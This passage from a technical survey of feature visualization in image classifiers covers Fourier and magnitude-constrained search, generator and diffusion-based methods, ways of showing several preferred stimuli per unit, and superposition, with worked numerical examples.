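where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform and w multiplies each coefficient by a fixed factor that is larger for coarse gratings. They also re-expressed the colours to remove the correlation between red, green and blue in photographs.

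A plain gradient step applies the factor w twice, once in the gradient for z and once when z becomes an image. If w is inversely proportional to frequency, a grating with stripes ten times as fine changes 100 times more slowly than it would if all the factors were equal. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that evens out step sizes, which reduces the difference to roughly tenfold. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient consistently favours it.

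A total-variation penalty moves the peaks of the objective, while Fourier parametrisation changes only the path the search takes towards them. If there are several peaks, a different path can lead to a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method led to different peaks or only sped up the search, because plain gradient ascent kept improving as they gave it exponentially more steps. Some published pictures may therefore show a point where the search stopped before reaching a peak. This makes it harder to compare runs from different starting points, since two runs may differ only because neither has finished.

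Their side-by-side pictures show less noise with either method and the best results with both. They report no scores and warn that differences in settings make a fair comparison difficult.

### Deeper networks and vision transformers

These methods worked well on GoogLeNet and on VGG, another convolutional classifier. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the methods failed on some newer networks, no matter how many random transformations they used. Two of the three networks tested were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In each block, an attention layer exchanges information between patches, and a feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. Any patch can affect any other from the first attention layer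 on, so units in a vision transformer lack the limited receptive fields of units in a convolutional network.

Fel and colleagues used the Fourier method to compute ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 classes and averaged their spectra. Fine gratings were much stronger in these images than in photographs, which had not happened with LeNet or VGG. They suspect that slowing changes to the fine gratings is no longer enough in very deep models.

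Their own method, MACO, gives the search no control over contrast at all. It calculates the average magnitude r of each grating over a large set of photographs, then keeps these magnitudes fixed and adjusts only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

The motivation for MACO is that people recognise objects mainly from the phases. At each of 256 steps, MACO adds random noise and takes a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.

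MACO extends the 2009 constraint of Erhan and colleagues, which fixed only the norm of the whole image, by fixing the Fourier magnitude, and so the contrast, at every frequency. This also fixes the norm, because the squared norm is proportional to the sum of the squared magnitudes. Different runs can still produce different images. If a pattern moves across the image and wraps around at the edges, only its phases change, so every shifted copy also meets the constraint.

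Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search that adjusts pixels, using 500 class images for each network. They measured the distance in the network's internal layers between these images and photographs of the intended class, and how often six other classifiers assigned the images to that class.

| Network | Distance: MACO | Distance: Fourier | Distance: pixels | Accuracy of other classifiers: MACO | Accuracy of other classifiers: Fourier |
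|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT (transformer) | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT (transformer) | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

The distances favour MACO partly because it gives every image the spectrum of an average photograph. The other classifiers provide better evidence because they played no part in the search. Their accuracy was still lower for ViT than for ResNetV2, and Fel and colleagues say that the pictures become more abstract as models become more complex. They also report an experiment in which people had to predict the networks' responses.

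A separate test on FlexiViT shows that the fixed spectrum does not explain the improvement by itself. The test used FID, a standard measure of how much a set of images differs from real photographs, where lower is better. With random transformations, MACO scored 211 and the Fourier method 259. Without them, MACO scored 325, slightly worse than the Fourier method's 313, although MACO remained slightly ahead on the distance measure. The full method produced clearer, more natural-looking images, but they were further from the unit's maximum. Their average class score was 5.1, compared with 11.7 without the transformations and the transparency mask, which fades out unimportant areas.

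The older constraints also work on vision transformers if one chooses the right units. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) combined total variation, random shifts, random colour changes and added noise. They tried this on 38 models but worked mostly on the 12-block ViT-B16. Pictures optimised for individual numbers in the queries, keys and values of its attention layers looked like noise at every depth. Pictures for units in the feed-forward layers, which expand each patch's 768 numbers to 3,072, showed textures in early blocks and whole objects in later ones.

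Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the layers, since with only 768 numbers, each has to respond to several unrelated things. This is called superposition, and it would make a single picture uninformative under any constraint. But they did not rule out another possible explanation. The 3,072 numbers have passed through a non-linearity that acts on each one separately, whereas queries and keys affect the network only through sums of products. Rotating the queries and keys in the same way would leave those sums unchanged, so there is no particular reason for an individual entry to mean anything.

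Ghiasi and colleagues also show that recognisable pictures do not require an architecture with limited receptive fields. One feed-forward feature produced a picture that resembled gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, the feature was active in the patches with gravel but not in those with the lizard, although every patch could have influenced every other. They report no scores for their pictures and no measure of agreement between runs.

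Later work uses the same constraints. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* adjusts Fourier coefficients to suppress fine noise. *VITAL* (2025) relies mainly on statistics from real photographs, but keeps total variation and a norm penalty to clean up pictures of intermediate units in ResNet50. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The paper divides each frequency component of the gradient by its frequency and applies total variation to the model's compressed version of the image. Under the same constraints, it also compares pictures of single channels with pictures of sparse autoencoder features to separate the effect of superposition from that of the search.

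### Changing the network instead of the search

One can also reduce the noise by training the network differently. In adversarial training, a second search looks for the small change δ to each training image that causes the largest error, and the network learns from the changed image. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise the average of

max L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the network's error and ε limits the size of the change.

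In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They searched for images that maximised the activation of units in the layer just before the classifier's output, without any penalty, blur or random transformation. For the ordinary network, the resulting images usually looked meaningless or much like the starting image. For the adversarially trained network, the images showed recognisable features, and a unit produced the same concept whether the search started from noise or from various photographs. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also contained that concept.

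The architecture and image size stayed the same in this comparison, so large images, strides and pooling are not enough on their own to produce unrecognisable results. The trained network's sensitivity to small changes also matters. In an ordinary network, faint noise can raise the activation considerably, so the search can succeed without producing anything visible. Adversarial training makes such noise less effective.

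In another experiment that supports this, they altered one photograph to make its activations in that layer match those of a quite different photograph. They could get close without visibly changing the picture when they used the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network required changes far larger than those it had learned to resist, and the altered picture came to resemble the second photograph.

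The agreement between starts is the closest match to the 2009 result for large photographs, but different starts produced the same concept, not the same image. The team judged this by eye, mostly on networks trained to distinguish nine broad categories. Wang and Ponce's evidence for several separate peaks also came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so different starts may well have reached different peaks that showed the same kind of thing.

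Pictures from adversarially trained networks also do not show what an ordinary network responds to. Adversarial training changes the features a network learns and slightly lowers its accuracy. If an ordinary network relies on faint patterns that people cannot see, a clear picture from an adversarially trained version will not show them.

### Whether the constraints distort the picture

A picture made with any of these methods may reflect the constraint instead of the unit. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) calls regularisation a "pre-interpetation" needed before anyone can interpret the image by intuition. Engstrom and colleagues likewise argue that the effects of the model become difficult to separate from those of the added assumptions.

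A first-layer unit shows how large the distortion can be, because the right answer is known: its preferred stimulus is its own filter. Suppose that the filter combines two gratings of equal strength, one with stripes a single pixel wide and one that repeats every 20 pixels. If the search maximises

w·x − λ‖x‖² − λR(x)

with β = 2 in the total variation R, then each grating's strength in the result is proportional to 1/(1 + 4 sin²(πf)), where f is its frequency in cycles per pixel. The fine grating has f = 1/2 and gets a factor of 0.20. The coarse one has f = 1/20 and gets 0.91. The picture therefore shows the fine grating at only 22% of the strength of the coarse one, although the unit weights them equally. A smooth picture is no evidence that a unit ignores fine detail.

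Large shapes are harder to attribute to the constraint. Blur and total variation involve only neighbouring pixels, so they cannot supply the outline of an animal. Yosinski and colleagues point to pictures of beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels, and conclude that the classifier's weights must contain information about how parts are arranged. This is a good argument for hand-written constraints, but it does not apply to an image generator trained on photographs.

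Comparing units helps in a similar way. If the search produces different pictures for two units under the same constraint and from the same starting point, the difference must come from the units. Features shared by all the pictures, such as smoothness or a typical range of colours, may come from the constraint. Repeating the search under several constraints also helps. Yosinski and colleagues recommend viewing the results from all four of their settings together. A shape that appears in all four is less likely to be an artefact of any one setting.

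A search without the constraints would also rest on an assumption. As Olah and colleagues explain, the direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the distance between images. A search that adjusts pixels treats a change in fine noise as no larger than an equally strong change in a broad shape. A unit's response to noise may also be irrelevant to someone who wants to know how it responds to photographs.

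MACO takes its spectrum from photographs, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Fel and colleagues describe methods without a learned image model as faithful because they depend only on the network under study, but MACO also depends on those photographs. A unit that detects fine mesh may respond most to images with far more fine detail than the average photograph, and MACO cannot produce them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the natural spectrum, particularly to reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue.

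The choice of settings adds another bias. Yosinski and colleagues picked four of 300 combinations of settings because the images looked recognisable, which partly explains why their pictures are recognisable. Other units, for which no one tuned the settings, provide a fairer test, but a recognisable picture can still leave out much of what excites the unit.

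## Constraints learned from photographs

Blur, total variation and a fixed spectrum affect fine detail and contrast, but they contain no information about what a whole bell pepper looks like. From 2016 on, researchers therefore tried constraining the search with neural networks that had learned from photographs what natural images look like.

### Searching through an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped adjusting pixels. They used a generator G, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into a colour image. The search changes only the code z:

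z* = argmax [h(G(z)) − λ‖z‖]

where h is the activation of the unit under study and λ = 0.005 sets a small penalty on large codes. The chain rule gives the gradient:

∂h/∂z = (∂G/∂z)ᵀ ∂h/∂x

Here ∂h/∂x is the pixel gradient from ordinary activation maximisation, and the matrix ∂G/∂z records how each pixel changes with each number in the code. The search excludes any part of the pixel gradient that no change to the code can produce, including fine noise that might raise the activation. A change to the code also alters many pixels together, which makes it easier to form a whole object.

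The generator came from earlier work by Dosovitskiy and Brox, who had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations in CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. They trained it to approximate both the original photograph's pixels and the activations that the photograph produces in a middle layer of CaffeNet. They also trained it to produce images that a discriminator, another network being trained to tell generated images from photographs, would classify as photographs.

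Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for four layers of CaffeNet. Codes from convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers produced coherent objects. They suggest this happens because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small area, so the search has to adjust each area independently of the rest of the picture. Local connections seem to have made these pictures worse, although convolutional codes are also much longer and may simply be harder to optimise.

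The team chose the settings that gave the best-looking images and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit.

Searches from different random starts often produced images with the same composition. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the images usually showed a close-up of a single plant against a green background. These were colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, whereas Erhan and colleagues no longer found such agreement at 20 × 20. But the agreement may be due to the generator, since searches on a similar network without one had produced visibly different images for the same class. Photographs of cardoons also vary much more than the computed images.

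### Transfer to other networks and datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well their generator worked with networks other than the one it had learned to reverse, because otherwise each new network would need its own generator. It worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 types of scene, even though the generator had learned from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects. The results were less sharp for a network that recognised human activities in video frames. That network had both a modified architecture and different training images, so either could be the reason.

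The generator transferred less well to other architectures. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet, both trained on the same ImageNet photographs as CaffeNet, and the images got worse as the architecture became less like CaffeNet's. They could not tell whether this was because the generator suited CaffeNet best or because gradients become less useful in deeper networks. Either way, clearer images from one network do not show that it has learned clearer features than another.

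The generator also worked for units inside CaffeNet, even those that respond to small patterns instead of whole objects. Its pictures often matched those from a method using hand-written constraints, but it drew human and animal faces badly. In the scene network, the generator also produced pictures of people on television for one unit that people had labelled a television screen detector.

### From maximisation to sampling

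Later in 2016, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, tried to get more varied images by sampling. Bengio, who had worked on the 2009 report, was a member of the team. They aimed to draw images from

p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) p(x)

where y = c means that image x belongs to class c. This is the formula behind the clamped sampling of 2009, with a class in place of the clamped unit. In 2009, one deep belief network supplied both factors. Here a classifier supplies the first and a separate model of photographs supplies the second, so either can be replaced without retraining the other.

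Each step changes the image as follows:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y = c | x)/∂x + noise

The first term makes the image look more like a photograph of any kind, and the second makes it look more like class c. The noise helps different runs reach different images. Without the first term and the noise, the search is unconstrained. If p(x) is a Gaussian, the first term becomes the decay that Yosinski and colleagues used.

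No one can write down p(x) for photographs, but the method needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising auto-encoder that has learned to remove Gaussian noise with a small variance σ² provides an approximation:

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

where R(x) is its cleaned-up version of x. Suppose that an image has one pixel, whose values follow a standard Gaussian. The true gradient at a value of 2 is −2. With σ² = 0.01, the best possible denoiser turns 2 into 1.980, so the formula gives −1.98.

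Sampling pixels directly worked poorly, because the auto-encoder was a bad model of photographs and the image changed too slowly. Sampling the generator's codes was faster. The best images came from combining the generator with CaffeNet's lower layers, so that together they acted as the auto-encoder for the codes.

The method only approximates its target distribution. One version used a step size of 1 for the classifier term and noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, whereas the standard sampling rule requires a standard deviation of about 1.4 for a step of that size. That version was therefore much closer to maximisation than to sampling, and its images were about as uniform as before.

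The second term may also explain why Simonyan and colleagues got unclear images when they maximised a class's probability. The gradient of a probability contains the probability as a factor. With 1,000 classes, this factor is about 0.001 at first, so the search starts with a very small gradient. Taking the logarithm removes the factor, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey. They also prefer the log probability to the class score because maximising the score for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, can activate the "impala" unit just as strongly.

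### Matching the statistics of real photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer adjust the image without a generator until its activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those of a set of reference photographs. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of that class. For an intermediate unit, they are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

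The method sorts each channel's activations by size, then compares them with the sorted activations of the same channel in the reference. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 0, 1 and 4 at four positions in the computed image, and 0, 2, 3 and 0 in the reference. Sorting both sets pairs 5 with 3, 4 with 2, 1 with 0, and 0 with 0. The average squared difference is (4 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, and the search changes the image to reduce it. This discourages repetition, because a picture with twenty dogs' eyes would have too many high activations in the channels that detect eyes. But sorting discards the positions, which may be why the method has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

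For intermediate units, the team multiplies each activation by a score for how much it contributes to the unit under study. Otherwise, the picture for a unit that detects ears might include grass, because many photographs of animals contain grass.

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to identify the class shown in each picture. For ResNet50 classes, it was correct for 67% of their pictures, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. For a large vision transformer with 32 × 32 patches, the figures were 56%, 18% and 66%. MACO had done much better in tests by Fel and colleagues, which used different networks and scored the pictures with different classifiers, so MACO's settings may explain part of the gap.

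In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. In one task, they rated how well a picture matched the photographs that most activated an intermediate unit. This task favours VITAL, which uses such photographs as references. Describing a picture without hints was a fairer test, but it covered only classes.

Recognisable class pictures are weak evidence about class units in this case. In the main version of the method, the search minimises a quantity that does not include the class unit's activation. The references depend only on the class label, and the comparison uses earlier layers that all classes share, so replacing the unit's weights with random numbers would give the same picture. The picture shows how the network represents photographs of the class, but not which parts of that representation the unit uses. Pictures of intermediate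 units do depend on the unit, which affects the choice of references and the contribution scores.

### Diffusion models

Some diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, use a text prompt to determine what the image shows. *Diffexplainer* (2024) searches over such prompts. Zhou and colleagues describe its goal as finding the prompt whose images activate the unit most on average. The prompt is a list of numbers that need not correspond to words, and the gradient passes back through all the denoising steps.

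Zhou and colleagues object that this method can find only images that some prompt produces. It might work well for a class such as "candle", but less well for a texture that has no name. They prove that if no prompt gives a distribution close to the ideal one, the results must be further from natural images than necessary. When they tried a similar method restricted to real words, it reached an activation of only 1.4 for one feature, while the other methods reached about 15.

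Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model without prompts. It aims to draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the natural-image distribution, s(x) is the activation and β sets how much the activation matters. With β = 0, the samples are ordinary natural images. Suppose that 1% of images contain a pattern that gives an activation of 5, and the rest give 0. With β = 1, the pattern appears in 60% of samples, and with β = 2 in 99.6%. A higher β thus makes the samples more specific to the unit but less like a random selection of photographs.

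The formula follows from asking for the smallest departure from natural images that reaches a given average activation m. Zhou and colleagues measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Let q_β be the distribution in the formula and Z the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. For any q with average activation m,

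KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every such q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals q_β. For the same average activation, q_β is therefore at least as close to natural images as a rule that keeps only images above some threshold.

Clamped sampling is closely related to weighting p(x) by exp(βs). It multiplies p(x) by the sigmoid of the activation s, which is almost equal to exp(s) when s is well below zero. Unlike exp(βs), which keeps growing with s, the sigmoid levels off at 1, so clamped sampling hardly distinguishes between images that turn the unit on and images that activate it far more strongly.

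At each denoising step, EnergyDPS does the following:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image x̂ behind the current noisy one.
2. The sampler takes an ordinary denoising step.
3. It then moves the image a little further in the direction that raises s(x̂), by an amount proportional to β.

To sample exactly, the third step would have to use the average of exp(βs) over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, which no one knows how to compute efficiently. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation for the single estimate x̂. Early on, when the noisy image could still turn into many different images, x̂ is a blurry average of them and its activation may not be representative. In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switched off the third step whenever the activation exceeded a cap. The proof that the method samples from q(x) applies only to the ideal version.

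### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a network from DINOv3, a family of image networks trained without labels. They call it "ResNeXt Large" but probably mean ConvNeXt Large, because DINOv3's convolutional models are ConvNeXts and the reported layer, with 768 channels of 16 × 16 units, fits that architecture. Both architectures are convolutional.

The features came from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, trained on one middle layer. For each of 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, each method produced four images with roughly equal activations, between 15 and 17 on average. Four people and two language models rated how clearly the four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made them.

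| Method | Human mean, as reported | Mean of all four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 |

The reported human means match the averages for the first three people in the detailed results, though the third column also includes the fourth person. EnergyDPS scores higher than MACO with or without that person, but the panel was small and its members disagreed about how much higher. One person gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57.

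Another problem with the MACO comparison is that it did not include the method of Fel and colleagues, if the appendix is accurate. The appendix expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a search that adjusts pixels. Fel and colleagues' method is called magnitude-constrained optimisation and adjusts only Fourier phases. The paper is a preprint from May 2026, so these details could still change.

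EnergyDPS took twice as long per image as the search labelled MACO and needed almost twice the memory, about 14.6 gigabytes, on a high-end graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues report that finding the ImageNet photographs that most activate a feature took 4,252 seconds. Searching for many features together takes less time per feature, since a single pass through the photographs can record the activations of all of them.

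Zhou and colleagues also used EnergyDPS to compare 100 transcoder features with 100 individual units. GPT-5.4 gave the features an average score of 2.90 and the units 2.24, and 74% of the features but 28% of the units passed a threshold of 2.5. A better image model therefore does not make every unit easy to interpret. They attribute the difference between features and units to superposition.

For one feature, the images changed with the activation level. At lower activations, the samples showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court. At higher activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activations would probably have missed the court.

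### What the generator contributes

A strong image model can make any unit's pictures look realistic, so realism is weak evidence about the unit. The model can also hide what the unit responds to. For example, the two-pixel unit with weights 3 and 4 has a preferred stimulus of 6 and 8 at a norm of 10. If a generator can only draw images with two equal pixels, the best it can produce at that norm is 7.07 and 7.07. This picture wrongly suggests that the weights are equal, but the error is hard to detect from the activation, which is 49.5 instead of 50.

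An image model can also add things that the unit ignores. In their 2016 paper on the generator, Nguyen and colleagues argued that grass in a picture for the "lawn mower" unit is evidence that the unit responds to grass. This evidence is weaker if the image model has learned that lawn mowers stand on grass. If a unit's activation depends only on whether there is a mower, the factor exp(βs) is the same for every image with a mower. If nine out of ten photographs of mowers contain grass, so will nine out of ten sampled images of mowers, however large β is. The same is true of clamped sampling, and a more exact sampler would not help.

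In the 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues tested directly whether the generator imposes realism. They trained three networks, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus 1,000 altered copies. The copies were cut into quarters and randomly reassembled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator then produced normal-looking pictures for the ordinary classes and cut-up, oddly coloured or blurred ones for the altered classes. The generator had never been trained on altered photographs, so these oddities must have come from the classifiers.

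A second experiment examined classes whose generated pictures didn't show a whole object in a typical pose, such as "school bus" and "tabby cat". Only 2% of the training photographs for "school bus" and 3% of those for "tabby cat" showed one. For five such classes, the team moved the typical photographs into new classes and trained another network. The pictures generated for the new classes showed whole buses and standing dogs. Whole objects had therefore been missing more because of the training photographs than because of a weakness in the generator.

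These experiments show that the generator can draw unnatural things when a unit responds strongly to them, but not what it draws when a detail has little effect on the unit's response, as in the lawn mower example. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues cite the altered classes as evidence for the method, but accept that a powerful image model raises the risk of misleading pictures and call for more rigorous ways to evaluate them.

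Zhou and colleagues accept that their pictures depend on the diffusion model. When they replaced it with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, one automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another hardly changed. Neither measures whether the pictures still showed the same concepts, which would be more relevant here. They also warn that a model of natural images may miss unnatural patterns that are important for the network.

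Another of their experiments shows how little a high activation constrains the rest of the picture. They gave the sampler a second goal of matching a text description of a great white shark. As they increased this goal's weight, the pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. The researchers chose this outside influence, but a diffusion model's own biases could affect a picture in the same way.

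Researchers can check a suspicious detail by changing it in a real photograph. The 2019 survey describes a search for images that made a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds, although the generator had learned from photographs that included birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network still described a bird.

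## Showing several preferred stimuli for one unit

A constraint can make the picture of a unit look natural, but it may still show only one of several things that activate the unit. Some researchers therefore compute several pictures per unit. Others now visualise combinations of units instead of single units.

### Pose, appearance and unrelated things

A unit can have several preferred stimuli because it responds to the same thing in different positions or poses. The simplest example is a complex cell, which responds to a grating at any phase. A more elaborate example is CaffeNet's output unit for "convertible", which responds to cars seen from the front and from behind. One picture describes such a unit fairly well if the reader knows that the unit also responds to shifted or turned versions.

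A unit can also respond to several kinds of image within one category. CaffeNet's "grocery store" unit responds to rows of fruit and vegetables, to a scene with a cashier, and to the front of a shop seen from the car park. These images share a label but hardly any shapes or colours. A single picture would be correct but leave out most of what the unit responds to.

A single picture of a unit's preferred stimulus is misleading when the unit responds to unrelated things. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

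Runs from different starts can produce different results in all of these cases, and one can't tell from the activations alone which case applies. The boundaries between cases also depend on human judgement, since one could count the front and the back of a car as two looks. But the distinction matters because the available remedies work for some cases and not others.

### Starting from clusters of photographs

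In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune set out to show every type of image, or facet, that activates a unit. They suspected that ordinary activation maximisation gives muddled pictures partly because the objective does not specify a facet, so different areas of the picture develop towards different ones. Their solution was to choose the starts instead of drawing them at random. For an output unit, the method works as follows:

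1. Collect all the training photographs of the unit's class, about 1,300.
2. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Shorten each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a technique that puts similar lists close together.
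5. Divide the map into k clusters, with k = 10.
6. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and start activation maximisation from the average.

For a hidden unit, the team instead searched 50,000 validation photographs for the 1,000 images or patches that activated it most, and recorded the activations of the unit's own layer. Averaging 15 photographs worked better than using 1, 50, 100 or 200.

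The ten starting points for "bell pepper" led to pictures that included a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The "movie theater" pictures included rows of seats inside and the building's exterior by day and by night. The "bow tie" pictures showed the tie alone, on people and on cats. CaffeNet classified two of the "grocery store" pictures as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. These classifications are understandable because many training photographs of grocery stores show little except rows of produce.

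Hidden units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. In the third layer, the facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In higher layers, they differed in the number of objects and, higher still, in what they showed, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches far away. The team picked the published examples by hand to show this variety, so the examples are not evidence of how common it is.

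Some units in the fully connected hidden layers seemed to mix different things. The pictures for one looked like a combination of a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks. The unit may represent a general category, "something underwater", or a mixture that serves many classes. The clusters may also have been impure, so that turtles and divers were averaged together. The team tried two other visualisation methods, including the backward projection of Zeiler and Fergus, but could not settle the question.

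The team's other experiments give some evidence that the ten pictures differ because of what the unit responds to, and not only because the searches had ten different starting points. The team took two photographs of the same class from different clusters, blended them in eight proportions and started a search from each blend. The results usually showed one facet or the other, for example ostrich heads against a blue sky or distant ostriches on a grassy plain, rather than a hybrid. One would expect this if the unit has separate peaks that each attract nearby starts.

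Some starting images also had little effect on the result. Searches that began with a stuffed or cut-open pepper ended with a whole one. For some fully connected hidden units, a white photocopier and a truck both led to a yellow dog. The 2019 survey claims that different starts often converge and cites *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, but that paper reports convergence only as individual cases, without a count, and most of its pictures show different starts leading to different results.

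The objection still holds for details that don't affect the unit. If the background doesn't affect the activation, its gradient is close to zero, and the search leaves the blue sky in the starting image roughly as it was. The more natural colours that the team lists as an improvement may therefore come from the averaged photographs. To find out, one could swap the backgrounds of two finished pictures and check whether the activations change.

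The method also can't determine how many facets a unit has. With k = 10, it produces ten images whether the unit has two facets or fifty. The team describes finding the true number as an open question.

### Rewarding differences between pictures

Olah and colleagues considered chosen starts only a limited success. In *Feature Visualization* they compute several pictures of a unit at once and add a diversity term, which rewards the pictures for being different from one another. They compare pictures by the patterns they contain, using the activations of a layer. For each picture they calculate a table G, called a Gram matrix, with the entries

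Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. The search then maximises

Σ h(x_m) − λ Σ cos(G_m, G_n)

where the first sum covers all the pictures and the second all ordered pairs of different pictures. The cosine is 1 for two tables that are proportional to each other and 0 for two that have nothing in common.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and in one picture only channel 1 is active, with an activation of 3 at the top left. The picture's table has a 9 in the first entry and zeros elsewhere. Moving the pattern to the bottom right leaves the table unchanged, so the cosine between the two versions is 1 and the term doesn't reward the move. Replacing the pattern with one that activates only channel 2 reduces the cosine to 0. The term therefore does little to show a unit's tolerance of shifts, but it does steer the search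 towards different patterns.

In one example, an ordinary search produced a picture with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves. Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit mostly responds to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. For a unit in a higher layer, the term revealed several types of ball.

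Olah and colleagues warn that the term may also add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes, or make the pictures differ in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, one might want separate pictures of footballs, golf balls and tennis balls, but the term does not guarantee them.

A first-layer unit shows how this happens, because it has only one preferred stimulus, its own filter. Suppose that the filter has norm 1, that every picture must have norm 10, and that the search computes two pictures. For simplicity, let the penalty depend on the angle between the pictures themselves, an option that Olah and colleagues also mention. If the pictures lie at an angle θ on either side of the filter, the search maximises

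20 cos θ − 2λ cos 2θ

With λ = 2, the best angle is zero and both pictures show the filter. With λ = 3, the best angle is about 34°, so the two pictures are 67° apart, but each still reaches 83% of the maximum activation. The pictures then appear to show two facets of the unit, although it has only one.

Continuing both searches with λ = 0 would reveal this error, because both pictures would return to the filter. Details that don't affect the activation would still go undetected, because nothing in the search would remove them.

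### Superposition

Multiple pictures can show that a unit responds to both cats and cars, but they don't explain why a network would have such a unit. The unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several features, which are properties of the input such as the presence of fur. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as a layer of n units representing many more than n features, each as a direction in the space of the layer's activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic units.

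When there are more features than units, not every feature can have its own unit. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), features can share units when far fewer features are active at any time than there are units, and there are far fewer units than features. For example, suppose that two units represent three features, and that a cat adds (0.5, 0.87) to their activations, a car adds (0.5, −0.87), and grass adds (−1, 0). A later layer can detect cats by adding 0.5 times the first activation to 0.87 times the second, and cars by subtracting the second term instead of adding it.

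| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat detector | Car detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 |
| car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 |
| grass | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a rectifier replaces negative values with zero, each detector responds only to its own feature as long as only one feature is present at a time. When a cat and a car appear together, both detectors output only half their usual value. This error has little effect on the network's overall performance if the combination is rare.

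Activation maximisation of unit 1 favours a picture with both a cat and a car, because the two together activate the unit twice as strongly as either alone. Such a picture would suggest a strange concept that the network does not use. If the search produces only a cat or only a car, the picture does not show that the unit also responds to the other. Even a full set of pictures for unit 1 would be of limited use, because the network can tell cats from cars only by combining unit 1 with unit 2.

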